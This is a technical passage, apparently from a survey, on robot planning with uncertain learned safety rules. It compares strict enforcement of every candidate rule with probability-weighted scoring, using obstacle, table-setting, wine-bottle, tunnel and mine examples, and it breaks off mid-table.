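The researchers behind the 2018 method later ran into the cost of strictness directly. In Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, a robot learns about obstacles from how people move around them. Let θ describe one possible arrangement of obstacles, and let F be the set of all arrangements consistent with the demonstrations. The guaranteed-safe set is

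> G = the intersection, over all θ in F, of the places that are safe under θ.

This is the set the split enforces if every candidate is in the strict set, except that the rules here concern places and there may be infinitely many of them.

Suppose someone walks around the lower left corner of a box. The path shows where the left and lower sides are, but the box could extend any distance up and to the right. The intersection of the possible safe regions excludes every place that any of these boxes would cover. With several obstacles, the remaining area may be tiny or split into parts with no safe route between them. An earlier method from the same group planned only within this area, and Chou and colleagues argue that this leaves no feasible plan in most realistic settings.

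They propose to accept a small probability ε of a violation instead:

> minimise the cost of the plan, subject to Pr(the plan is safe) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability comes from a prior over arrangements, restricted to those in F. Being more restrictive does not raise an arrangement's probability, so the size principle does not apply here. The robot also updates its beliefs when its sensors detect an obstacle or a free space, and then replans.

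In effect, this planner chooses its own strict set. It can ignore any group of candidates with a total probability of up to ε, and it picks the group that most hinders the task. If a designer sets ε to 0.3 in the vase example, the planner ignores candidate B, which has probability 0.3, and fetches the fork. A designer who instead dropped the least probable candidate, C, would gain nothing, because C contains no prohibition. But the risks can add up if the planner ignores a different group for each task. Over ten tasks, ignoring a different 5% of the probability each time could give a 50% chance of at least one violation, whereas a fixed strict set with 95% of the probability keeps the chance at 5% for all ten together.

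Chou and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks.

In the first, a quadrotor (a small drone with four propellers) carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown extent, after a single demonstration. It had 30 time steps, too few to satisfy every possible constraint and still arrive in time. When the researchers drew the true constraint at random from those consistent with the demonstration, their planner violated it 0.54 times per run on average. A planner that sampled possible constraints and enforced as many as it could averaged 1.30 violations, and an optimistic planner that avoided only obstacles it was sure of averaged 9.10. The number of violations varied widely for all three planners.

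The second task was to move a seven-joint robot arm from below a shelf to above it, after two demonstrations. The cost function was the total movement of the joints, in radians.

| Planner | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues' method | 8.19 |
| Same planner without demonstrations or assumed box shapes | 18.24 |
| Optimistic planner | 143.31 |

On the way, the arm hit a box that none of its candidate arrangements included. No single obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the program switched to arrangements with two boxes and planned again. Its list of candidates had lacked the true rule, and it recovered only because a sensor detected the collision and the collision did no lasting damage. A robot that breaks a rule about the order of dishes has no sensor to detect the mistake, so it finds out only if someone tells it.

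In the third task, a quadrotor flew through a maze with five uncertain obstacles, described by 30 numbers in total. The planner that stayed within the guaranteed-safe set still reached the goal, but its control effort was 6.29, almost five times the new method's average of 1.28. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51 because it explored a passage that was probably a dead end.

This comparison shouldn't count too heavily against strict enforcement of temporal rules. The quadrotor could detect obstacles two metres away, and extra constraints kept it out of positions where it could no longer avoid a collision. It could therefore approach a doubtful area, look, and turn back if necessary. A robot setting a table can't use a camera to find out in advance whether people would object to it placing the bowl before the plate.

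### Acting only where every candidate agrees

Learning theorists study the same kind of caution in programs that sort examples into two classes and may decline to answer. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) ask how often such a program can answer if it must never be wrong. They use the term "coverage" for the share of cases the program answers.

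Their strategy keeps all the hypotheses that classify every training example correctly. The program answers a new case if all the surviving hypotheses agree and declines otherwise. If the true hypothesis was on the original list and the training labels contain no errors, it is among the survivors, so a unanimous answer is always right. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with zero error has higher coverage, for a reason similar to CoCoRL's. If the survivors disagree about a case, either side may be right.

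They also show how quickly coverage grows. With m training examples and a finite list H of hypotheses, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

> 1 − (1/m) · O(|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where O(…) hides a constant factor. The size of the list enters directly rather than through its logarithm, so a long list can require a great many examples. If any subset of the 28 usual orders could be the true rule, the list has about 268 million entries, and the bound promises nothing until the number of examples is of that order. The bound has to hold in the worst case, however. When people vary their orders at random, ten demonstrations remove nearly all the false rules.

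With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no coverage at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which a straight boundary separates the classes, but any program that must never be wrong has to decline every question. They prove a coverage guarantee for the same kind of boundary in easier cases, such as data from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. With Chou and colleagues' obstacles, too, an infinite set of arrangements sometimes leaves a usable route and sometimes doesn't.

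The split treats each candidate as a classifier that marks behaviour as permitted or forbidden, and the agent acts only where every candidate in the strict set says "permitted". The guarantee against errors carries over, but the coverage bound doesn't, because it assumes that the training examples are typical of later cases and include both classes. Demonstrations are examples of permitted behaviour only, and people choose them by habit. (In El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, the same abstentions help to decide which examples a person should label.)

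High coverage is also less useful to a robot than to a classifier. A classifier that declines 1% of cases still answers the rest, but a robot may need every step to complete its task. If a task has twenty steps and the candidates disagree independently about each one with probability 0.01, the robot can complete only about 82% of such tasks without a detour.

The number of surviving rules is likewise a poor measure of how much they hinder the robot. If all 28 usual orders survive as rules, they permit only one of the 40,320 ways to lay the table, but the robot can still lay it. A single false rule about the vase, however, is enough to make it leave the fork in the drawer. When the learner drops every rule that an accepted run breaks, each demonstration obeys all the remaining rules, so the robot can always repeat one without breaking a rule, provided its situation is the same and it can reproduce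 the movements. Shah and colleagues' tolerant method does not guarantee this, because a surviving rule may conflict with some of the demonstrations. With either method, surplus rules can hinder the robot when something changes. If the only clean fork is still in the dishwasher, a robot following the rule "fork before spoon" has to wait for it, even though the spoon is ready.

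## What happens when the candidate safety rules together block the task?

Extra prohibitions often do no more than make a robot go without a fork or wait a few minutes, but some combinations keep it from completing anything. Chou and colleagues found a spatial version of this problem, in which the area that was safe under every possible arrangement of obstacles was tiny or split into parts. Temporal rules can cause the problem in three ways. The robot may be able to obey all the rules only by doing nothing, each candidate may prohibit what another requires, or the robot may reach a point where every available action breaks some rule.

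### Idle obedience

Suppose two people have told the robot how to lay the table, and they disagree about the plate and the bowl.

| Probability | Formula | Safety part | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (¬b U p) ∧ F b | ¬b W p (no bowl before the plate) | F p ∧ F b |
| 0.5 | (¬p U b) ∧ F p | ¬p W b (no plate before the bowl) | F p ∧ F b |

Both people want the same finished table, but a robot that places one piece at a time can't put down either. If it starts with the plate it breaks the second rule, and if it starts with the bowl it breaks the first. Both rules hold for as long as the table is bare, so the shield can always permit the robot to wait, and the bare table is inside the winning region. Nothing in the shield's computation indicates a problem. The expected completion is 0, whereas placing the pieces in either order would give 0.5. (A robot with two arms could put both pieces down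 in the same step, unless the rules use the stricter "until" of Shah and colleagues.)

The candidates' probabilities do not affect this outcome. If the second candidate had a probability of only 0.01 but stayed in the strict set, the table would remain bare, even though placing the plate and then the bowl would satisfy the true rule with probability 0.99.

A conflict can also involve more than two rules. A robot can obey any two of "plate before bowl", "bowl before spoon" and "spoon before plate", but if it has to obey all three, it can't place any of the pieces. Order rules block one another if they form a loop, where following them from piece to piece leads back to the starting piece. The loop also blocks every piece that has to wait for a piece in it.

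Shah and colleagues' template rules out loops within a single candidate but not across several. Loops across candidates can appear if the learner keeps rules that some accepted runs break, or if the candidates come from people who disagree, such as the two culinary experts.

*Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (2011) rules out a similar loophole in control theory. It shows that every strategy it considers allows at least one run, since a controller might otherwise "surreptitiously satisfy the safety objective by blocking the system". This condition still lets an agent obey the rules by doing nothing, because standing beside a bare table forever is a valid run.

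### Crossed candidates

Suppose the kitchen has two bottles of wine, one for tonight and one for an anniversary, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Let a mean that the left bottle is open and b that the right one is. The candidates are G ¬a ∧ F b and G ¬b ∧ F a, each with probability 0.5.

| Behaviour | Expected completion | Chance of breaking the true safety part |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right bottle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
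| Open the left bottle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open both | 0 | 1 |
| Open neither | 0 | 0 |

Under the split, the robot must not open either bottle, so the guests get no wine. The two prohibitions are compatible, as are the two goals, but each prohibition rules out the other candidate's goal.

This happens because the split separates each prohibition from the goal that came with it. If the left bottle is off limits, the right one is meant for tonight. Neither candidate forbids both bottles, so the robot enforces a combination of rules with probability 0. The posterior implies that exactly one bottle is forbidden, but the constraint doesn't use that information.

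More candidates can make this worse. Suppose one of twenty bottles is reserved, and each is equally likely to be the reserved one. Each of the twenty candidates prohibits opening a different bottle and requires the robot to open one of the others. Opening any one bottle would complete the task with probability 0.95, but the strict set prohibits opening all twenty.

A wrong guess is also worse here than in the disagreement about plates and bowls. If the robot places the plate and the bowl in the wrong order, it breaks a rule, but the guests still have both. Opening the wrong bottle breaks a rule and also leaves the right one unopened.

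### No legal action

Suppose a train is in a tunnel, and the signal at the far end is red. One candidate rule forbids stopping in the tunnel, and another forbids passing a red signal. If the signal stays red, the train breaks the first rule by stopping and the second by driving on. The robot at the bare table could at least wait, but the train has no permitted action.

A shield that enforces both rules from the start, with a correct model, can detect this in advance. Suppose the tunnel has three sections, the train moves one section per step, and the signal may turn red at any time. The procedure for finding the winning region first deletes the state in which the train is in the last section and the signal is red. A train in the middle section has to move into the last section, where it may find the signal red, so the next round deletes the middle section, and the round after that deletes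 the first. The shield then has to stop the train before the tunnel and keep it there, even when the signal is green. This prevents the emergency and satisfies the rules, but the train never gets through the tunnel.

If the signalling system guarantees that a green signal stays green until the train has passed, the designer can add this to the model, and the shield will let the train enter on green. A train can still get trapped if it is already in the tunnel when the shield starts to enforce both rules, or if the model is wrong.

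The split therefore needs a safe way to wait, such as stopping outside the tunnel, that the agent can reach from anywhere the task takes it.

Stopping can do harm when other people need the road. One example involves Waymo's driverless taxis, although they weren't obeying a list of inferred candidate rules. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out of action. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests delayed the replies, and some cars got stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the magazine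 Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and says a stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### The freezing robot

Robots that navigate crowds can fail in a similar way, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner judges every way forward to be unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that a usable path typically exists.

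Trautman argues that better predictions of where people will walk can't solve the problem in general. Many researchers tried to improve these predictions because a planner that predicts each person's path separately becomes less sure of it with every step into the future, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole room. But even if the robot knew exactly where everybody was going to walk, it would still have to find a path through the space they left free, and a dense enough crowd leaves none. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can be enough to force a detour. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

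People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly. It starts with a separate prediction for each and multiplies these by a factor for every pair at every moment,

> 1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the range of the effect, and α is a number slightly below 1. The factor is close to 0 if two paths nearly meet and close to 1 if they stay well apart, so the likeliest joint prediction is one in which everybody gives way a little. Trautman rejects the alternative of assuming that people will always yield to the robot, because that would make it aggressive. If somebody doesn't make room, new observations outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

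Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities close to one person per square metre, the best version of the joint planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, reports that planners trained by trial and error still often freeze in crowds, and that the remedies depend on reliable predictions and a good balance between safety and progress. In tests reported in *HiCrowd* (2026), existing planners frequently froze when they met dense oncoming crowds, and a robot that followed a group of people heading the same way froze much less.

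A robot under the split resembles the frozen robot in that a good course of action often exists but the planner can't select it. For example, at least one of the two bottles is fine to open. Knowing with more confidence which candidate is true would solve the problem with the bottles, whereas more confidence in the individual predictions doesn't prevent freezing in a dense crowd. Trautman's remedy relies on the fact that people may step aside for a robot, so it doesn't apply to a rule, which stays the same however the robot behaves.

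The right fix for a robot that is standing still depends on why it stopped. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that sometimes waits for people to clear, although its path isn't blocked, because its cost function favours plans with little forward movement. A designer can fix this by changing the costs. Under the split, a larger reward for finishing the task can likewise help a robot that could move but waits, but not one whose enforced rules block every goal.

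### Testing for a block before acting

The simplest precaution is to check, before the robot starts, whether it can reach any candidate's goals without leaving the winning region. For a co-safe goal, the check works backwards from success:

> R₀ = the states in the winning region where the goal is complete
>
> Rₘ₊₁ = Rₘ, plus the states in the winning region that have at least one action whose every possible outcome is in Rₘ

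If the starting state is in the set once it stops growing, the robot can guarantee the goal while obeying every enforced rule. If not, the designer can repeat the calculation with "at least one possible outcome" in place of "every possible outcome". If the starting state is still outside the set, the robot can't reach the goal under these rules even with luck. In the wine example, R₀ is empty for both goals because no state in the winning region has an open bottle.

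The designer should test each candidate's goals separately. At the table with the vase, the robot can still place the plate and the bowl even though it can't fetch the fork, so the shield blocks only part of the task.

A goal can also fail the test because the model is too pessimistic. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump that has to keep a mine from flooding. The pump must stay off when there is methane in the air, because running it could cause an explosion. In one version, the researchers also required the controller to bring the water down eventually whenever it rose too high. No controller could guarantee this, because the model allowed the methane to stay forever. The researchers made the goal attainable by assuming that the methane clears for at least two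 steps in a row, again and again. No finite observation can prove this assumption false, so a monitor can only warn the engineers if the methane hasn't cleared for a long time.

Testing whether the candidate rules together block the task takes only computation and doesn't change the safety guarantee. If they do block it, the robot still can't lay the table, but it can report at once that it is stuck or ask which rule is real.

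### Finding the rules that conflict

If the test shows that the rules block a goal, the designer will want to know which ones are responsible. A minimal conflicting set is a set of rules that together block the goal, but would no longer block it if any one of them were removed. A designer can find one by removing the enforced rules one at a time and repeating the test after each removal. A rule goes back in only if removing it makes the goal reachable.

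Suppose the robot has to place a plate and a bowl under four rules: stay away from the vase, no bowl before the plate, no plate before the bowl, and keep clear of the centrepiece. The procedure first removes the vase rule. The goal is still unreachable, so that rule stays out. Removing either order rule makes the goal reachable, so the procedure puts each one back after testing it. Removing the centrepiece rule leaves the goal unreachable, so that rule stays out too. The two remaining order rules form a minimal conflicting set. Each rule needs only one test, because removing a prohibition never makes a reachable goal unreachable.

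There may be several conflicts, and this procedure finds one at a time. If the robot also has contradictory rules about the fork and the spoon, relaxing a rule about the plate won't be enough to let it finish setting the table.

With crossed candidates, the minimal conflicting set can be misleading. It contains only the prohibition on opening the right bottle, because no other rule blocks opening that bottle. It omits the same candidate's requirement that the robot open the left bottle, so the designer has to look up which candidate each prohibition came from.

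Once the conflict is known, there is still a choice of which rule to relax. That choice might depend on the harm from breaking each rule or on each candidate's probability. Choosing by probability amounts to dropping an improbable candidate from the strict set. Either way, the bound on violations rises, to 0.5 if the two order rules each have probability 0.5.

### Planning for the least violation

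Another approach is to let the planner decide which rules to break. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each formula φᵢ a reward and look for a trace that maximises

> the sum of the rewards of all the formulas that the trace satisfies.

If n formulas are ranked from most to least important and the i-th has a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, satisfying a formula earns more than satisfying all the less important ones together. With five formulas, the rewards are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the last four add up to 15. Tůmová and colleagues combine all the formulas into one automaton with the rewards on its transitions and search it once, whereas testing every subset of the formulas could take 2ⁿ searches.

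In the paper's example, two aerial vehicles and a ground vehicle have to rescue three captured units guarded by seven enemy targets. Each rescue earns a reward of 10, and each vehicle brought back undamaged earns 1. The vehicles can't rescue everyone, and they can't complete the rescues without losing at least one vehicle. The best plan sacrifices an aerial vehicle, rescues two of the three units and brings the other two vehicles home.

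Prohibitions and goals are on the same list here, so an important goal can outrank a minor prohibition. The robot that left the stove burning because the blue cup was in the way would turn the stove off if the designer ranked the stove above the cup. In the example with two bottles of wine, the planner would open one if it gave each candidate formula a positive reward.

However, the agent no longer has a strict guarantee. Assuming the true rule is on the list, a plan that breaks the safety parts of candidates with total probability q has probability q of breaking the true safety part. The method also requires a deterministic model, in which every action has exactly one outcome.

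Another drawback is that a formula counts as either satisfied or violated. Once a car has crossed into the wrong lane, returning quickly doesn't reduce the violation. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) uses a graded "level of unsafety" for vehicles that must reach a destination even if they have to break some rules. In a test, an autonomous golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane, although without road rules the best route would have cut through the oncoming lane.

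*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a format that sorts safety rules into priority levels and gives each rule a weight. For inferred rules, a designer could set the level by the harm a violation would cause and the weight by the rule's probability. A likely rule about cups would then never outweigh an unlikely rule about fire, but the designer would have to know how harmful each violation is.

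Some robots give up part of a rule without any explicit ranking. In a simulation for *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot in a factory was supposed to stay 1.2 metres away from people. With 10 pedestrians, it came no closer than about a metre and had no collisions. In denser crowds, no route kept the full distance, so the robot accepted smaller gaps to keep moving. With 50 pedestrians, it had about 2.5 collisions per run.

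### Repairing the rules at run time

Georgescu and colleagues change the rules while the agent is running. They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which each specification requires the system to do certain things (the guarantees) if the environment behaves in certain ways (the assumptions). The guarantees can include both safety rules and goals, and computing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes far less time than from LTL specifications in general.

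In the mine, two of the guarantees are

> G(high water → X pump)
>
> G(methane → X ¬pump),

where X means "at the next step". The first says that the pump must run after the water has risen too high, and the second that it must be off after methane has appeared. If both happen at once, the controller has no legal action. The original specification avoids this by assuming that they never do.

A monitor watches for events that contradict the assumptions. When it finds one, the repair takes four steps:

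1. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to allow what has happened.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the second program works out how the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses this to look for weaker guarantees. It tries small changes before larger ones.
4. The second program builds a new shield from the result.

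The researchers prove that the agent's current state is inside the new winning region, so the agent has a permitted action again. In the mine, the repair drops the false assumption and changes the first guarantee to G(high water ∧ ¬methane → X pump). Weakening the methane rule instead would also have removed the conflict. The two formulas don't show which danger is greater, but the researchers considered an explosion worse, so they kept the methane rule.

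The experiment compared several controllers in a simulated mine where methane and high water could occur together. The reward was negative because it counted costs such as electricity.

| Controller | Average reward | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for the original rules | −747 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired in advance | −1,018 | 100% |
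| Learner with a shield repaired at run time | −765 | 100% |

The adaptive shield hindered the learner far less than the fixed one did. Its perfect score for obeying the rules is less impressive because the runs were judged by the same repaired rules it enforced. No controller could have obeyed both original rules once methane and high water occurred together.

In the second test, a submarine in the video game Seaquest had to rescue divers without running out of oxygen, but its oxygen began to deplete twice as fast as the specification assumed. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test run with a fixed shield and in none with the adaptive shield. One repair dropped the goals of rescuing divers at two of the four depths and kept the oxygen rule. The average score still fell from 225 in training to 59, and even a shield repaired in advance reached only 76.

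In the game, the repair gave up goals to keep a safety rule, as the split would. In the mine, it had to weaken a safety rule because the safety rules conflicted. If the rules were inferred, such a repair could weaken the true one. The method doesn't use probabilities, so a small logical change may affect a very likely rule while a larger one would affect only an unlikely rule. If the repair weakened the safety part of any candidates, the designer would have to add each such candidate's probability to the bound on violations.

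Georgescu and colleagues' method starts a repair when the environment contradicts an assumption, but two candidate order rules can stop a robot from placing anything on the table even when the environment behaves as expected. A designer could instead start the repair when the reachability test fails. That would be best done before the robot sets off, because the method pauses the agent's normal operation during a repair, and the search can be slow for large specifications. A train approaching a red signal in a tunnel can't wait for the result, although a table-setting robot can.

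## How does the split compare with scoring each candidate rule as a whole?

A designer can avoid blocked tasks by making no candidate rule strict. The agent then looks for the behaviour that scores best across the list, and it will break a prohibition to reach a goal if the candidates that favour the goal are probable enough. Shah and colleagues call this planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS). They score each candidate formula as simply satisfied or failed, regardless of whether the robot broke a prohibition or left a goal undone.

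### Four ways to score a run

Let wᵢ be the probability of candidate i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the run satisfies that candidate and −1 otherwise. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria, and a designer picks one for the robot to maximise.

- Most likely: sᵢ for the candidate with the highest wᵢ, ignoring all the others.
- Maximum coverage: Σᵢ sᵢ, which counts candidates and ignores their probabilities.
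- Minimum regret: Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ.
- Chance constrained: Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ again, but only over the most probable candidates, added in order until their total probability is at least 1 − δ.

They recommend maximum coverage for rules that come from several experts and minimum regret for rules inferred from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas have most of the probability.

Minimum regret is the closest to the split. Because candidate i is the true rule with probability wᵢ, averaging over chance in the environment gives

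> expected value of Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ = 2 · Pr(the run satisfies the true rule) − 1.

Maximising this score therefore means maximising expected completion, which is the split's objective without its constraint. A robot that follows the split can never have a higher expected completion than one that follows minimum regret, and any shortfall is due to the constraint.

The name "minimum regret" is a little misleading, because in decision theory it usually suggests a worst case. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define a policy's regret under a given reward function as the best value any policy could achieve minus the policy's own value. They then choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all the reward functions that might be right. This criterion, called minimax regret, doesn't use probabilities.

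Suppose a robot has one egg left, and its owner wants it fried with probability 0.6 and boiled with probability 0.4. A correct egg is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so either way of cooking it has a regret of 1 if the owner wanted the other. Tossing a coin to decide has an expected regret of 0.5 whichever the owner wanted, so a robot using minimax regret would toss the coin, even if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. Under Shah and colleagues' criterion, the robot would fry the egg.

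Their criterion minimises expected regret, which *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines alongside worst-case regret. The best achievable score under each candidate doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the behaviour that minimises expected regret also maximises expected completion. The split uses the worst case for prohibitions and the average for goals.

### From a list of formulas to one automaton

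Shah and colleagues track every candidate at once by replacing each formula, after every step, with what the rest of the run must still satisfy. In the earlier example, the two candidates have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and only the first requires the plate before the bowl.

| What has happened | What remains of the first rule | What remains of the second rule | Minimum-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|
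| Nothing yet | G ¬c ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) | G ¬c ∧ F b | not settled |
| Plate | G ¬c ∧ F b | G ¬c ∧ F b | not settled |
| Plate, then bowl | G ¬c | G ¬c | 1 |
| Bowl first | broken | G ¬c | 0.4 |
| Wrist too close | broken | broken | −1 |

The first rule can be in four conditions and the second in three, but only these five of the twelve combinations can occur. A rule that has only prohibitions left counts as satisfied. The run ends when every candidate is satisfied or broken, and the robot then receives its score.

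In the worst case, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidates. But candidates inferred from the same demonstrations overlap so much that most combinations never occur. Shah and colleagues' 25 table-setting formulas produced an automaton with 3,025 states. Pairing each state with each of the 256 possible sets of placed objects gave a planning problem with 774,400 states, which they solved by trial and error in simulation. Because the facts alone determine how the automaton moves, the learner could use each simulated placement to update its estimates for all the automaton's states at once, which made learning faster and more consistent.

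A designer who puts a shield in front of this automaton has to change when it gives reward. At the table with the vase, the shield keeps the robot away from the fork, so candidate C, which requires the fork, is neither satisfied nor violated. The run never settles, and the robot gets a reward of 0 whether or not it places the plate and the bowl. Giving each candidate's share of the reward as soon as its goals are complete solves the problem.

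### What happens to the goals

Shah and colleagues tried the criteria on a small map with a start and four corners (T0, W0, W1 and W2). In one example, every candidate rule prohibits T0, and the candidates differ only in which other corner the robot must visit: W0 with probability 0.4, W1 with 0.25 or W2 with 0.35. Under minimum regret and maximum coverage, the trained robot visited all three, in every possible order. Under the most likely criterion, it always visited W0 and only sometimes the others. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained criterion dropped the candidate for W1 because the probabilities of the other two already add up to 0.75.

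So when goals are compatible, a robot that maximises expected completion pursues all of them, even the improbable ones. A goal with probability 0.01 still adds 0.01 to the score, and the extra trip subtracts nothing unless the designer penalises time. In MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores*, Ankit Shah describes the robot as "hedging its bets", which fits this example well.

When goals exclude each other, the robot doesn't hedge at all. With the single egg, it fries the egg every morning and never boils it. Boiling it on 40% of mornings, to match the probabilities, would seem fairer to the second candidate but would complete the true goal less often:

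> 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for always frying.

This is right if the probabilities represent doubt about one person's wishes. If they represent the weight given to each of two people's wishes, the person who likes boiled eggs never gets one. A designer who wants the two to take turns has to build that in separately.

The robot doesn't always give up the least probable goal. If visiting W0 ruled out both other corners, the robot would visit W1 and W2, which together have probability 0.6, and skip W0, even though it is the most likely corner. The choice also depends on the chance of success. If the robot ruined half the eggs it tried to fry but never failed at boiling, frying would be worth only 0.3, so it would boil the egg.

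All of this also applies to the split, which handles goals in the same way once the shield has removed the forbidden actions.

### When stricter rules sit inside looser ones

The plate-and-bowl candidates are nested, so any run that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one. *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019) gives an example with three levels. The strictest rule requires the robot to visit W1, W2 and W3 in that order, the next requires all three in any order, and the loosest requires only W1.

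A run that follows the strictest rule satisfies every candidate and scores 1, the maximum, however the probabilities are divided. Even if the strictest rule had probability 0.05, the next 0.15 and the loosest 0.8, a robot using minimum regret would visit the places in order. The most-likely criterion would require only W1. The chance-constrained criterion would require all three places in any order at δ = 0.1, and only W1 at δ = 0.3.

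Ambiguous instructions can also produce nested candidates. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a translator that returns a set of formulas when a command has several readings. For example, "while avoiding A" may apply to one part of a task or to all of it. Avoiding A throughout satisfies both readings, so a robot that maximises expected completion does that whenever it can.

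So caution about false rules isn't unique to the split. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* makes this criticism of PUnS. If the teacher only cares about the bowl, a robot that always places the plate first gives up flexibility without any benefit.

Nesting guarantees that the two methods agree only if the robot can satisfy the strictest candidate. Suppose the plate is locked in a cupboard. The robot leaves the table bare under the split, but under minimum regret it still puts down the bowl, which has a 0.7 probability of satisfying the true rule and a 0.3 probability of breaking it.

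Time can separate the two policies as well. In the small examples, Shah and colleagues discounted the score by a factor of 0.95 per step. With two nested candidates, let w be the probability of the stricter one and k the number of extra steps it takes to obey it. Breaking it scores 1 − 2w, so obeying is worthwhile only if

> 0.95ᵏ > 1 − 2w.

With w = 0.3, the robot accepts a detour of up to 17 steps, and with w = 0.05, up to two. A robot following the split takes the detour however long it is.

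### The table-setting experiment

Shah and colleagues' dinner-table experiment provides the most useful evidence on nested and overlapping rules. They used the list of 25 formulas in which the true rule ranked fourth, because it was their most uncertain list. Of the 40,320 possible orders for the eight pieces, 6,720 obey the true rule.

They trained one policy for each of four settings and ran each policy 20,000 times in a simulation where each attempt to place a piece had an 80% chance of success.

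| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the automaton | Runs with a violation | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

(MIT News reports six mistakes in 20,000 runs rather than three.)

They also ran each policy 20 times on a real robot arm. The arm broke no rules under the first three settings, but it broke a rule in eight of the 20 runs under the "most likely" criterion.

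Acting on only the most probable formula was the worst choice here. That formula lacked one of the real order constraints, and the policy based on it broke the true rule in about half of its simulated runs, as one would expect if the robot placed two pieces in either order with equal chance. The policy produced 10,215 different orders, and at least 3,495 of them were forbidden, since the true rule allows only 6,720.

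The other three are harder to rank. Shah and colleagues describe minimum regret as the safest criterion but the least creative. It clearly produced less variety, using 29% of the valid orders while the chance-constrained policies used 63% and 73%. A robot that tries to satisfy 25 formulas also obeys some false order rules, which exclude harmless ways to set the table. The difference in safety is less certain. Three violations against five could easily be luck, and even three against thirteen might reflect how well each policy happened to be trained.

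At δ = 0.3, the robot planned with only three formulas. Shah and Shah's poster lists probabilities of 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20, which fit the number of formulas kept at each setting. If the true rule ranked fourth, as the paper reports (the poster ranks it third), the robot had dropped it and still broke it in only 13 runs. Together, the three remaining formulas must then have contained the real order constraints.

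A shield would have changed little for the minimum-regret policy. Its three violations probably came from the way the robot chose actions during the tests. It didn't always take the action with the highest estimated value but picked at random, with probabilities proportional to

> exp(estimated value / 0.01).

An action valued 0.1 below the best one is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen, while one valued 0.01 below is only 2.7 times less likely. Slips should therefore happen mainly where the learner can't yet tell a good action from a bad one. A shield that enforced all 25 safety parts would have blocked these slips, because the true rule was on the list. It would also have restricted the robot to the orders that minimum regret already favoured.

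The experiment doesn't compare the split with expected scoring in cases where the two disagree. Shah and colleagues explain that the robot found runs that satisfied all 25 formulas together, so no prohibition conflicted with a goal. *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah's thesis, similarly attributes the low error rate to satisfying as many candidates as possible at once.

### When a prohibition blocks a likelier goal

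Shah and colleagues' fourth small example, Case 4, does contain such a conflict. It uses the same map, and every candidate again prohibits T0.

| Probability | Formula |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | G ¬T0 ∧ G ¬W2 ∧ F W1 |
| 0.15 | G ¬T0 ∧ G ¬W2 ∧ F W0 |
| 0.8 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 |

(The paper prints W1 in both of the first two formulas, but its text refers to W0 and W1, and the poster shows three different places.)

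The robot can satisfy the first two candidates together by visiting W0 and W1, or satisfy the third by visiting W2, but it can't do both.

| Behaviour | Expected completion | Chance of breaking the true safety part | Minimum-regret score | Maximum-coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
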